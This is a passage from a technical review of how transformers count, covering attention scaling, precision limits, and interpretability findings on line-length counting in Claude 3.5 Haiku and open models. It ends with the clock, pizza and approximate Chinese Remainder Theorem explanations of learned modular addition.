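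Attention needs only a fairly small increase in the gap $\delta$ to stay sharp as the input grows. To hold 90% of the weight on one token, $\delta$ has to be about 9 for a thousand tokens and 16 for a million. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that softmax needs a gap that grows with $\log n$, whereas α-entmax, an alternative that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, can stay sharp with a fixed gap.

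One remedy is to multiply all the scores by a factor that grows with the length $n$. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) uses a multiple of $\log n$ for retrieval from very large collections of documents. Theoretical results have differed on how fast the factor should grow. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) derives $\sqrt{\log n}$ if the scores behave like independent Gaussian noise and $\log n$ in a geometric model. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) traces such differences to how many competing tokens score close to the maximum.

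### How soft attention can count exactly

*Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Strobl and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with suitable weights, a transformer with such scaling can count without error at every length. The paper starts from an older theorem about transformers with fixed weights, bounded position codes and layers that cannot amplify small differences without limit. In these networks, changing one input symbol changes any activation by at most a constant times $1/n$. If the answer depends on one symbol in a million, that symbol can barely affect the output, so exact counting at every length requires dropping at least one of these assumptions.

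Their construction lets the attention scores grow with $n$. Suppose that 3 of the first 10 tokens are 1s. One attention layer weights all ten positions equally and obtains 3/10. The next layer turns this fraction back into a whole number by using it as an address. If $C$ is the count so far, $i$ the current position and $n$ the full length, position $j$ gets the score

$$s_j = \frac{3n}{i}\,(2Cj - j^2) = \frac{3n}{i}\,\big(C^2 - (j - C)^2\big)$$

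which is highest at $j = C$. For $C = 3$ and $n = i = 10$, positions 2, 3 and 4 score 24, 27 and 24, so position 3 gets about 20 times the weight of each neighbour. Every position stores its own number as its value, and the output is therefore close to 3. Yang, Strobl and colleagues prove that the error stays below 1/4 at any length. When the network goes on to compare the count with another, an MLP rounds the outcome to exactly 0 or 1, using the steep ramp function described earlier.

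This is an exact discrete algorithm that runs on soft attention, with the same weights for every length. It is consistent with the dispersion theorem because its position codes, which contain $j$ and $j^2$, and its scores, which grow with $n$, are both unbounded. A standard transformer with a rotary code has neither feature, and the proof does not show that training would find these weights in a transformer that had both. For hard-attention transformers in general, Yang, Strobl and colleagues prove only that soft attention can approximate them as closely as desired. The intermediate values in those transformers need not belong to a finite set, so rounding cannot be relied on to remove the remaining error.

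### Numerical precision and layer normalisation

Proofs of this kind usually assume exact arithmetic. A 32-bit floating-point number can store every whole number only up to 16,777,216, or $4{,}096^2$, so a single coordinate cannot hold every $j^2$ exactly beyond position 4,096. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the limit is 256, or $16^2$. A network could spread the number over several coordinates, but it would have to learn to do so.

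Precision also limits how much information attention can move. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* proves this for reporting the count of the most frequent token. If the first half of the input lists the members of one set and the second half lists those of another, the highest count is 2 when the sets share a member and 1 when they don't. Telling these cases apart requires a lot of information about the first set to reach the second half, but $h$ heads with $d$ numbers per head and $p$ bits per number carry only $dhp$ bits. In a one-layer transformer, $dhp$ must therefore grow in proportion to the vocabulary or the input length, whichever is smaller, and larger weights or a bigger MLP cannot compensate.

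Layer normalisation was an early suspect, because it discards a vector's original length. Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023), in *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers*, had one-layer networks report how many pixels in a grid shared each pixel's colour. They trained on grids of up to 6×6 and tested on larger ones:

| Network | 6×6 | 10×10 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32% | 25% | 31% |
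| No softmax, no layer normalisation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No softmax, normalisation in the attention part | 99.97% | 81% | 30% |
| No softmax, normalisation in the MLP part | 97% | 41% | 28% |

The network in the second row still counted perfectly on 100×100 grids. It gives each pixel of the same colour a weight of about 0.23, adds the weights up, and rescales the sum with a linear layer. The network has no discrete step, and Ouellette and colleagues rounded its output before scoring it. If the ten colours are about equally common, each count on a 100×100 grid is near 1,000, so the rescaling must be accurate to within 0.05% for the rounded count to be correct. An approximate continuous mechanism can therefore extrapolate to grids almost 300 times as large as those in training if its error per item is small enough.

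Later results narrow Ouellette and colleagues' conclusion that standard transformers are architecturally unable to learn counting in a generalisable way. A BoS token avoids the averaging problem within the training range, and Shaffy and colleagues show that normalisation can even help. They study a single head that outputs the count as one number, which they then round. Without softmax, the same weights work at any length. With softmax, the steps between counts are even enough for rounding only if the bias token outweighs each counted item by a factor of order $L^2$, where $L$ is the maximum length. The read-out then has to magnify these steps by a similar factor.

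The required length of the network's vectors depends on the normalisation. If $L$ rises from 100 to 10,000, this length grows about 100-fold without normalisation, 1,000-fold with a fixed normalisation after attention, and only 32-fold if that normalisation has learned scaling factors. Normalisation after attention turns the count into an angle on a circle, and the beginning of an arc is straighter than the curve that softmax produces. The learned factors then provide part of the magnification the count needs. A fixed normalisation before attention is worse than any of these because it limits the attention scores, so beyond a certain input length no weights give the right count.

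### Counts beyond the training range

A network may have enough precision to represent a larger count and still fail to output the right number for it. Chang and Bisk trained transformers on runs of up to 50 items, and the transformers failed on longer runs even after learning to recite the numbers up to 100 perfectly.

Chang and Bisk then started some training sequences at a number other than zero. If a sequence starts at 60, the correct labels are 61, 62 and so on, and the network practises the high numbers without ever seeing more than 50 items. They also tested counting modulo 10, which restarts after every ten items, and selective counting, in which ten kinds of token each need their own count. The table gives the accuracy of four-layer transformers on sequences longer than those in training:

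| Position code | Shifted start | Modulo 10 | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 12% | 100% |
| Sinusoidal | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Learned absolute | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotary | 99% | 12% | 53% |
| Single number | 84% | 12% | 98% |

No position code did well on all three tasks. Only the shifted-start column shows performance on counts larger than those in training, since the selective counts never exceeded ten. Even the successful rotary network failed when the test sequences were four times as long as the training sequences. These scores are the best from five training runs, each measured at its best moment, so a typical run would do worse.

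The network may have scored high on the modulo 10 task without counting the tokens. All the tokens in that task are identical, and Chang and Bisk's analysis suggests that the network finds the first one and subtracts its position from the current position.

Older recurrent networks did much better. They read one token at a time and update a stored state, so adding one is the same operation whether the count is 5 or 95. A single-layer LSTM (long short-term memory network) generalised perfectly on all the tasks, and a simple recurrent network fell slightly short only on selective counting. Newer recurrent designs such as Mamba did worse. They restrict how the state can change in order to train faster, and Chang and Bisk suspect that this makes them less flexible.

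Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied how such a state represents a count. They trained recurrent networks to read between 1 and 20 items and then produce the same number of response tokens. The state contained a count that rose as the network read the items and fell as it responded. When they patched in the count from another sequence, the network usually produced the number of responses that matched the new count. The intervention worked less well for large counts and when the old and new counts were far apart. This suggests that the count is graded rather than fully discrete. But the same pattern could arise because small counts were more common in the data used both to train the network and to locate the count inside it.

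Two-layer transformers solved the task differently, by going back to the input at every step. Grant and colleagues replaced the entire vector at the latest position, after the first layer, with one from another sequence. In 96% of cases the output still followed the original sequence, so that vector could not have held a running count that the network depended on. The results fit a sum in which each item adds 1 and each response subtracts 1, and the network stops when the sum reaches zero. Softmax divides the sum by a total that grows with length, but zero stays zero, so the stopping point does not move. The step before it is harder to recognise in long sequences because the remaining difference shrinks. After 20 items and 19 responses with equal weights, it is only 1/39.

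Grant and colleagues also prove that a transformer that updates a running count from token to token needs another attention layer for every update, so a two-layer network has to recompute the count instead. A model that outputs its count as text can avoid this limit, because the number then becomes part of its input.

### When training finds a different solution

Training does not always produce a known exact solution. MAJORITY is the task of deciding whether a string contains more 1s than 0s. A one-layer transformer can solve it with uniform attention, by averaging the tokens and checking whether the average is above one half. In a 2026 experiment, minimal transformers with one-dimensional token vectors did not learn uniform attention in any of ten training runs. Instead, each token attended more to tokens with the same symbol, with scores of about +0.55 for the same symbol and −0.55 for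 the other. Yet after training on strings of 11 symbols with the Adam optimiser, the models were right on every test string of 301 symbols.

The learned weights differ from uniform attention but are just as exact. They treat 1s and 0s symmetrically, so the output still changes sign at exactly one half, at any length. The preference for like tokens helps a little by making the output about 25% larger than under uniform attention when the two symbols are nearly tied. With either solution, though, a majority of one moves the average by only about $1/n$. If the 301-symbol strings were random, about 9% of them had a majority of one, so the networks' thresholds must have been very precise.

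The training data affected accuracy as much as the architecture did. A string of even length can contain equal numbers of 1s and 0s, in which case the question has no answer. These ties were labelled 0. When ties made up about 22% of the training strings, average accuracy was 71%. Without ties, it was 96% at the same even lengths.

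## How does a large language model count characters in a line?

Golkar and colleagues trained their networks on counting alone, but language models also learn to count when it helps them predict ordinary text. Old emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and a model can only predict where such a line will break if it keeps track of the line's current length. Its input is a sequence of tokens that vary in length, with no character counts attached. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out much of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem.

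The test text was prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters without splitting words. Haiku had to infer the width from earlier lines, and by the third line it predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width. In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters, the current line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum." The word needs 10 characters with its space and full stop, but only 8 are left, so the next token should be a newline.

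### Adding up token lengths

The network's initial vector for each token already contains information about the token's length. Attention heads in the first layer turn these lengths into a running count of the characters in the line. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends only to the previous newline, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The newline is a reference point, much like the BoS token in the small networks.

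In the archival version of the study, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) describe one of these heads. For about the first four tokens of a line, it attends to the newline, favouring counts of 5 to 20 and suppressing counts of 30 to 80. After that, it favours a count of about 40, or roughly eight tokens of five characters each, and lowers this estimate if the tokens it attends to are short or raises it if they are long. When its attention is divided between the newline and later tokens, it blends the two estimates.

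The head therefore multiplies a rough number of tokens by an average length and adjusts the result. Its estimate stops growing after about eight tokens, so other heads with different ranges cover the rest of the line. Five heads in the first layer together predict the character count with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.93. Heads in the second layer refine this estimate, and eleven heads across the two layers reach an $R^2$ of 0.97.

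Attention affected the count about four times as much as the MLPs did, so Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this part of the analysis. But a transformer could use an MLP to round the count to a whole number, and they did not test whether this happens. The count becomes sharper over the first four layers, and the second-layer heads seem to contribute by estimating it again from better information.

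### Why the count lies on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens at each character count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95% of the variation among these averages. The averages formed a single twisting curve within those six dimensions, and the count changes along the curve.

The network could represent the count along a straight line, which would need only one dimension but would have to fit 150 values. Either neighbouring counts would be very close together or the largest counts would need very large activations, which layer normalisation would shrink. Giving each count its own dimension would separate the counts well but use 150 dimensions for one quantity.

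A curve is a compromise. As a simplified example, place the count $c$ on a closed loop by setting $\theta = 2\pi c/150$ and using the vector

$$\mathbf{v}(c) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos 2\theta,\ \sin 2\theta,\ \cos 3\theta,\ \sin 3\theta)$$

Every vector has length 1. In six dimensions, neighbouring counts are 0.090 apart, about twice the 0.042 on a plain circle of the same radius, because the extra waves make the path longer. With a separate dimension for each of the 150 counts, they would be 1.41 apart.

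The compromise also makes the vectors for some distant counts more similar than those for closer counts. In the example, the similarity between two vectors falls from 1 to −0.44 when the counts are 31 apart, then rises to just above 0 when they are 53 apart. Gurnee and colleagues found such rebounds in Haiku and call them "ringing". Waves explain at most 10% less of the variance in Haiku's curve than the best possible directions do, although the curve has two ends and is not exactly a sum of waves. Similar sine and cosine coordinates appear when language models add numbers.

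### How precise is the count?

The researchers also trained a probe to choose among the 150 possible counts. After the first two layers, its typical error (root mean square) was 5 characters. If the errors followed a normal distribution, rounding to the nearest whole number would give the correct count only about 8% of the time. A linear probe at the same point has a high $R^2$ of 0.985, but for counts spread evenly from 1 to 150, this also corresponds to an error of about 5 characters.

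The model represents high counts less precisely than low ones. To find units that respond to the count, Gurnee and colleagues used a *feature dictionary*, an auxiliary network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Ten of its features respond to character count, each over its own range. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count rises, and so do the probes' responses. The study doesn't report errors separately for low and high counts, so it is unclear how steeply precision falls. The widening may come from errors that build up over more tokens, or from training data that contains fewer examples of high counts, since only long lines reach them.

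### Comparing the count with the line width

Each newline token stores the width of the line it ends, and these widths lie on a curve separate from the curve for character counts. In the residual stream, the vectors for matching counts and widths are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, rotate one curve onto the other and bring the similarity close to 1. The rotation has a small offset that lines up each count with a slightly larger width, so these heads attend to the newline when the current line is nearly full.

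The same rotation works for every line width, which is another advantage of a curve. If the character count and line width lay on straight lines, an attention score could only multiply them. A count of 45 would score higher with a width of 60 than with a width of 50, and the score would not peak where the two are nearly equal.

Haiku uses sets of about three boundary heads with different offsets, because a single head can give similar outputs when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain. The heads' summed output forms a curve in two dimensions that separates all the relevant distances.

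Late in the network, Haiku combines this distance with the length of the word it predicts next. It represents the two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions. On a graph with the remaining characters on one axis and the word length on the other, a straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from average activations and applied it to real text. Given one random position that needed a newline and one that did not, the boundary ranked the first higher 91% of the time. Some mistakes occurred because Haiku cannot always predict the next word.

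The count only has to be accurate enough to decide whether the next word fits. If 8 characters are left and the word needs 10, a count that is 2 too low would make the word seem to fit. If the word needs 14, the count could be 5 too low and the word would still not seem to fit. An error of 5 would still cause many wrong decisions, so Haiku presumably relies on the more precise estimates in later layers. The newline also resets the count, so an error on one line does not carry over to the next.

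### Changing the count

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the curve's main directions from one early layer. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. In the "aluminum" example, they then replaced the activations encoding 42 characters with the averages for other counts, at the last two tokens in three early layers. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. A similar replacement worked for the number of characters remaining.

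The researchers could also disturb the count by changing the text. In records of code changes, the string "@@" marks a place where it can make sense to restart the count, and some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend to "@@" instead. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" example, without changing the length of the line, drew these heads' attention away from the previous newline and disrupted Haiku's newline prediction.

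Of 180 two-character strings, most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately from its original 0.79, and a newline usually remained the top prediction. A few strings strongly disrupted this prediction, and most of those were related to code or delimiters, such as ">>" and "}}". Strings that drew more attention away from the newline also tended to disrupt the prediction more. This is a correlation, and a stronger test would be to restore the original attention pattern and see whether the prediction recovers.

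The string also caused errors when Haiku was asked directly which of two lines was shorter. But if the text after "@@" was longer than the other line, Haiku correctly identified the other line as shorter. This suggests that it measured from the "@@" instead of from the start of the line, though the measurement itself may have worked well enough.

That fits Golkar and colleagues' proposal that a transformer selects the relevant input and then makes a continuous estimate. But the two steps are harder to separate in Haiku. The first-layer heads gradually move their attention away from the newline as the line grows, so the amount of attention it receives is part of the measurement. The boundary heads work in the reverse order, using the estimated distance to determine how strongly they attend to the newline.

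### Do open models count the same way?

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a project from T-Tech, repeated much of the analysis on models with public weights. They wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and looked for the layer where a linear probe read the count best:

| Model | Correct newlines | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in three directions |
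|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% across four sizes | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

Like Haiku, the stronger models have smooth curves and features that each respond to a range of counts. But the count is clearest in later layers than it is in Haiku, and three directions capture most of the curve, compared with six in Haiku. The probes are also less accurate. For evenly spread counts, the best $R^2$ in the table corresponds to an error of about 16 characters. Some of these differences may come from the method, because Sinii and Balagansky tested only one line width, and a linear probe can miss information on a curve.

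A model can contain a character count that a probe can read and still break lines in the wrong place. The two Pythia models have similar probe scores, but the larger one gets far more newlines right. Size does not fully explain newline accuracy either, because GPT-2 XL scores 19.7% and the much smaller Pythia-410m scores 63.8%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the models saw different amounts of wrapped text in training.

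These results are correlational, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, intervened on the curve in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing its three main directions at layer 5 raised the average error in line-break position from 7.6 to 22.5 characters at a line width of 150. Removing three random directions had little or no effect.

Llama's errors also grew with line width, as expected if its count is approximate. But they were largest when the context contained only one to three earlier lines, so much of the error may come from uncertainty about the width. Most errors were small, but some line breaks came 40 to 100 characters too early. A slightly noisy count alone is unlikely to cause errors that large.

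Cleaning up the curve did little to reduce Llama's error. Todd and colleagues first fine-tuned the model to place its newlines better, which reduced its average error across widths up to 300 from 13.5 to 4.6 characters. They then copied the fine-tuned model's position on an idealised helix, a corkscrew-shaped curve, into the original model, but the error fell only to 12.9. Noise in the count may not be the main problem, or the original model may rely more on directions other than the three used to define the helix, including those found from the averages. Those three directions came from probes, and removing them also had little effect at widths up to 150.

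The shape of the curve also depends on the range of counts analyzed. Sinii and Balagansky found that in Llama, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B the curve makes one turn in about 155 characters, almost exactly the line width they had chosen. When Todd and colleagues extended the range to 300 characters, the curve did not make a second turn in the same three dimensions, and the $R^2$ of their helix fit fell from 0.69 to 0.18. I think the turn therefore more likely reflects the range of the data than a count that restarts every 155 characters.

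The comparison step has a closer parallel in a larger model. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B to write sentences of a given number of words. Three attention heads track how close the sentence is to its target length, and their ranges overlap like those of Haiku's boundary heads. The same heads compare the current position in a string of characters with the length of earlier strings by aligning two curves, and the similarities show the same ringing. When the researchers replaced the activations at the ends of the earlier strings with those from shorter strings, the model predicted a correspondingly shorter string. Sentences with targets of up to 10 words were almost always the right length. Errors grew slowly for longer targets, and the median error was still below 4 at 24 words.

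### Are the features discrete counters?

Each of the ten features in Haiku responds to a range of character counts. Usually two or three features are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. With those strengths, the ten features closely reproduce the whole curve. If the features were discrete bins, each would cover about 15 of the 150 counts, which is too coarse to decide whether most words fit. Gurnee and colleagues treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same representation, and both depend on real-valued quantities.

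The dictionary itself may make the count appear to be divided into separate units. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dictionary of this general kind can cover a smooth curve with features that each respond to one stretch of it. Such local features are efficient because the dictionary can use only a few features to describe each activation. Finding them is therefore not evidence that the model itself divides the count into bins.

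Gurnee and colleagues found very similar ranges with dictionaries of three different sizes, so the ranges do not seem to depend on the choice of dictionary. But a feature that responds more strongly at 50 characters than at 45 still carries a graded signal. For the count to be discrete, as in an exact algorithm, later layers would have to round a slightly wrong value to the nearest whole number. The replacement experiments in Haiku cannot test this, because they always inserted the average activation for a whole number of characters.

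## Is learned modular addition exact or approximate?

Nobody can test Haiku's character count on every possible text, so it is hard to rule out that some later layer rounds it. Small networks trained on modular addition are easier to check. Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, because the hours start again after 12. The modulus $p$ is the number of hours on the clock, and the answer is the remainder when $a + b$ is divided by $p$. With $p = 59$, 50 + 20 gives 11.

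In modular addition, each number is a single token, so the network doesn't have to align digits or carry. With a modulus of 59 there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, so researchers can test a network on all of them. The networks usually have one or two layers, and several groups have analyzed the same few designs. This makes modular addition the best-understood case of learned arithmetic.

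### The clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for $p = 113$. The model soon memorised those pairs but failed on the others. It took about 10,000 passes through the training data to get nearly all the unseen pairs right, a delayed improvement known as *grokking*.

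By then, the network had learned to place each number on a circle. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ has the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, and the network stores it as a Fourier feature, the pair

$$(\cos w_k a,\ \sin w_k a)$$

At frequency 1, this is an ordinary clock with $p$ hours. At frequency 2, the hand goes round twice as $a$ rises from 0 to $p$. A full turn brings the hand back to the same place, so adding angles automatically reduces the sum modulo $p$.

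The network then combines the two numbers in a way that matches the rules for the cosine and sine of a sum. If $u = w_k a$ and $v = w_k b$ are the two angles, the rules are

$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u \cos v - \sin u \sin v$$
$$\sin(u+v) = \cos u \sin v + \sin u \cos v$$

For each possible answer $c$, the output weights multiply these values by $\cos w_k c$ and $\sin w_k c$ and add the products. By the same rules, the result is

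$$\cos w_k(a+b)\cos w_k c + \sin w_k(a+b)\sin w_k c = \cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

This cosine is at its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer, because its angle is then a whole number of turns. The logit of $c$ is a weighted sum of such cosines over a few frequencies. In exact arithmetic, this algorithm never makes a mistake, even though it works with continuous quantities.

The trained network follows the formula closely but not exactly. It relies on five frequencies, and a sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in its logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with this fitted sum, the loss on unseen pairs fell from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$, so the other 5% seems to be mostly noise that makes the answers slightly less certain. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it.

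*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes a similar test with a modulus of 31. The formula, fitted only to the training pairs, gave the right answer for every held-out pair in every training run.

### The pizza algorithm

The clock algorithm has to multiply features of $a$ by features of $b$. Attention can do this when its weights depend on the tokens. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers with constant attention weights, which can only average the two numbers before the MLP. The average is the midpoint between two points on the circle:

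$$\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

For a given sum, all the midpoints lie on one line through the centre. The points closest to that line form two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name "pizza". The direction of the line gives half the angle of the sum, and the factor in front can be negative, which puts the midpoint in the opposite slice. The MLP doubles the angle and removes the sign, so each frequency contributes

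$$\Big|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

This is the clock's logit multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are, and that factor is the algorithm's weakness. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have the centre as their midpoint even though their sums differ. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones still give a very weak signal.

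Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one circle in a trained network for $p = 59$. The network was then right on 32.8% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between $a$ and $b$. With three circles it was right on 91.4%, because numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits of a single circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

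The "clock" and "pizza" algorithms may be less distinct than their names suggest. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks and also examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both published networks, the activations for each frequency formed nearly the same disc just before the nonlinear step. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that networks do not naturally learn to place the sum directly on a circle at this stage. The clock formula can still describe the logits well, but even networks with trainable attention seem to compute them by adding points.

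### How large is the margin?

With one frequency and $p = 59$, the correct answer has a logit of 1 and its closest rivals have $\cos(2\pi/59)$. The margin is

$$1 - \cos(2\pi/59) \approx 0.006$$

An error of only 0.003 on each logit, in opposite directions, would be enough to make them tie.

The margin between the correct answer and the closest wrong answers is the same at every frequency, but which wrong answers are closest depends on the frequency. At frequency 12, answers that are 5 apart are adjacent on the circle, because 12 × 5 = 60 is one more than the 59 steps in a full turn. At frequency 18, answers that are 5 apart are almost opposite, and their logits differ by 1.99. A wrong answer's logit can therefore be close to the correct answer's at one frequency and far below it at another.

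The table shows the margin for $p = 59$ when all frequencies have equal weight. The four frequencies in the second row come from a trained network.

| Frequencies | Margin | Margin per frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 12, 18, 21 and 22 | 2.11 | 0.53 |
| All 29 | 29.5 | 1.02 |

With the four frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 19 away from the correct answer, and the margin is more than 350 times as large as with one frequency. The pizza factor reduces the margin for some pairs, but the worst case is still about 0.34 with these four frequencies, compared with 0.00015 with one.

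In the last row, the cosines add up to 29 at the correct answer and to −0.5 at every wrong one, so their sum is a flat line with a single spike. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found that a two-layer network with 512 hidden neurons learned all 11 possible frequencies for $p = 23$. They prove that in an idealised version of this network, the logits have a spike at the correct answer and spikes half as high at $2a$ and $2b$. These false spikes come from a version of the pizza factor and are too small to make the network's answer wrong.

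### How an MLP approximates an integral

These formulas don't show how an MLP with ReLU doubles an angle. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this for a transformer with constant attention and $p = 59$, whose main frequencies were the four in the table.

Almost every hidden neuron in this network responds mainly to one frequency. Its input follows a cosine wave shifted by some angle $\phi_i$, the neuron's input phase. Its output weights follow another cosine wave, whose phase is almost exactly $2\phi_i$. Apart from the pizza factor, the neurons at frequency $k$ together compute a sum that approximates the integral

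$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\Big[\cos\Big(\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2} + \phi\Big)\Big]\cos(w_k c + 2\phi)\,d\phi = \frac{2}{3}\cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

Each neuron acts as one rectangle under the curve being integrated. The neuron's phase determines which point on the curve sets the rectangle's height, and the size of its weights determines the rectangle's width. The sum over neurons is the total area of the rectangles.

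The doubled phase explains why this works. ReLU cuts off the negative half of a cosine wave, which produces new waves, including one at twice the angle with phase $2\phi_i$. The output weights have the same phase, so the two phases cancel and leave the term $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$, which is the same for every neuron. The other terms still depend on $\phi_i$, but they cancel when the neurons are added together if the phases are spread evenly around the circle, which He and colleagues describe as a majority vote among noisy neurons.

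He and colleagues also replaced ReLU with other functions in a trained network. The network still got every answer right with $|x|$ or $x^2$, but with $x$ or $x^3$ its accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance for 23 possible answers. ReLU is half of $x$ plus half of $|x|$, and only the second part helps, because it gives the same output for a midpoint and its mirror image.

A finite number of neurons can only approximate the integral. In Yip and colleagues' main network, the measured error was 3 to 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. They also proved upper bounds on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on every input. These bounds ranged from 48 to 70%, about 10 to 16 times the measured errors.

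Ignoring the pizza factor, if the measured errors affected every logit in the most harmful direction, they could change the difference between two logits by about 0.2 with all four frequencies, far less than the margin of 2.11. With frequency 12 alone, they could change the difference by about 0.06, which is ten times the margin for that frequency. The proved bounds support the explanation of the MLP, but they do not guarantee that every answer is right, because with four frequencies they allow a change of about 2.8, which exceeds the margin.

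Yip and colleagues trained 150 more networks from different random starting points. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron's input had the same main frequency as its output, and in another 27, fewer than ten of the 512 neurons were exceptions. The 100 networks had 358 main frequencies in total, and for 82% of these the measured errors were all below 10%. The phases were less regular, and only 54 of the 100 networks met Yip and colleagues' test for roughly even spacing. Numerical integration therefore describes most of these networks well, but not all.

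The exact spacing of phases may not matter much in a wide network. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with random input phases and matching output phases gives the right answer with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows.

### Secondary frequencies

The integral does not fully account for the network's logits. This network was supposed to use the pizza algorithm, but the clock formula fit its logits better, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 compared to 0.86 for the pizza formula. When Yip and colleagues considered only the part of ReLU that acts as an absolute value, the pizza formula fit better, with 0.99 compared to 0.85 for the clock formula.

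They explain the difference by a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. A neuron with a main frequency of 12, for example, also responds a little to frequency 24. The second wave adds a term proportional to

$$-\cos w_k(a-b)\,\cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

When $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite, the pizza factor is close to zero and $\cos w_k(a-b)$ is close to −1, so the extra term supports the correct answer where the main signal is weakest. When $a$ and $b$ are equal, the extra term works against the correct answer, but the main signal is strongest there. Adding the two makes the logits depend less on the distance between $a$ and $b$, as in the clock formula. Across the additional networks, about 84% of neurons had this doubled secondary frequency.

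### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks follow the same general plan, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the options to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a *coset*, and 10 is the only number in both sets.

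This does not work directly for a prime modulus such as 59, which has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an *approximate coset*, a run of numbers that are close together on the circle at some frequency. At frequency 12, neighbors on the circle differ by 5, so 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 form an approximate coset. A neuron that responds most strongly to an answer of 20 responds slightly less to 15 and 25, and less again to 10 and 30.

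Each frequency therefore produces a shortlist of scored answers that includes the correct one. The wrong answers on the shortlist differ between frequencies, so the correct answer gets the highest total score. McCracken and colleagues call this plan the *approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem* because a frequency only makes a number more or less likely, whereas an ordinary remainder rules it in or out.

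They also estimate how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it picks $m$ frequencies at random for a modulus $n$ and gives them equal weight. With probability at least $\rho$, the margin is larger than $\delta m$ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $n = 59$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the second term in the numerator is zero, and the condition becomes

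$$m > \frac{8.155}{2.447} \approx 3.33$$

Four frequencies are therefore enough for at least a 50% chance of a margin above 0.4. This estimate is cautious, since the four frequencies that Yip and colleagues found give a margin of 2.11. The formula requires seven frequencies to raise the probability to 99%.

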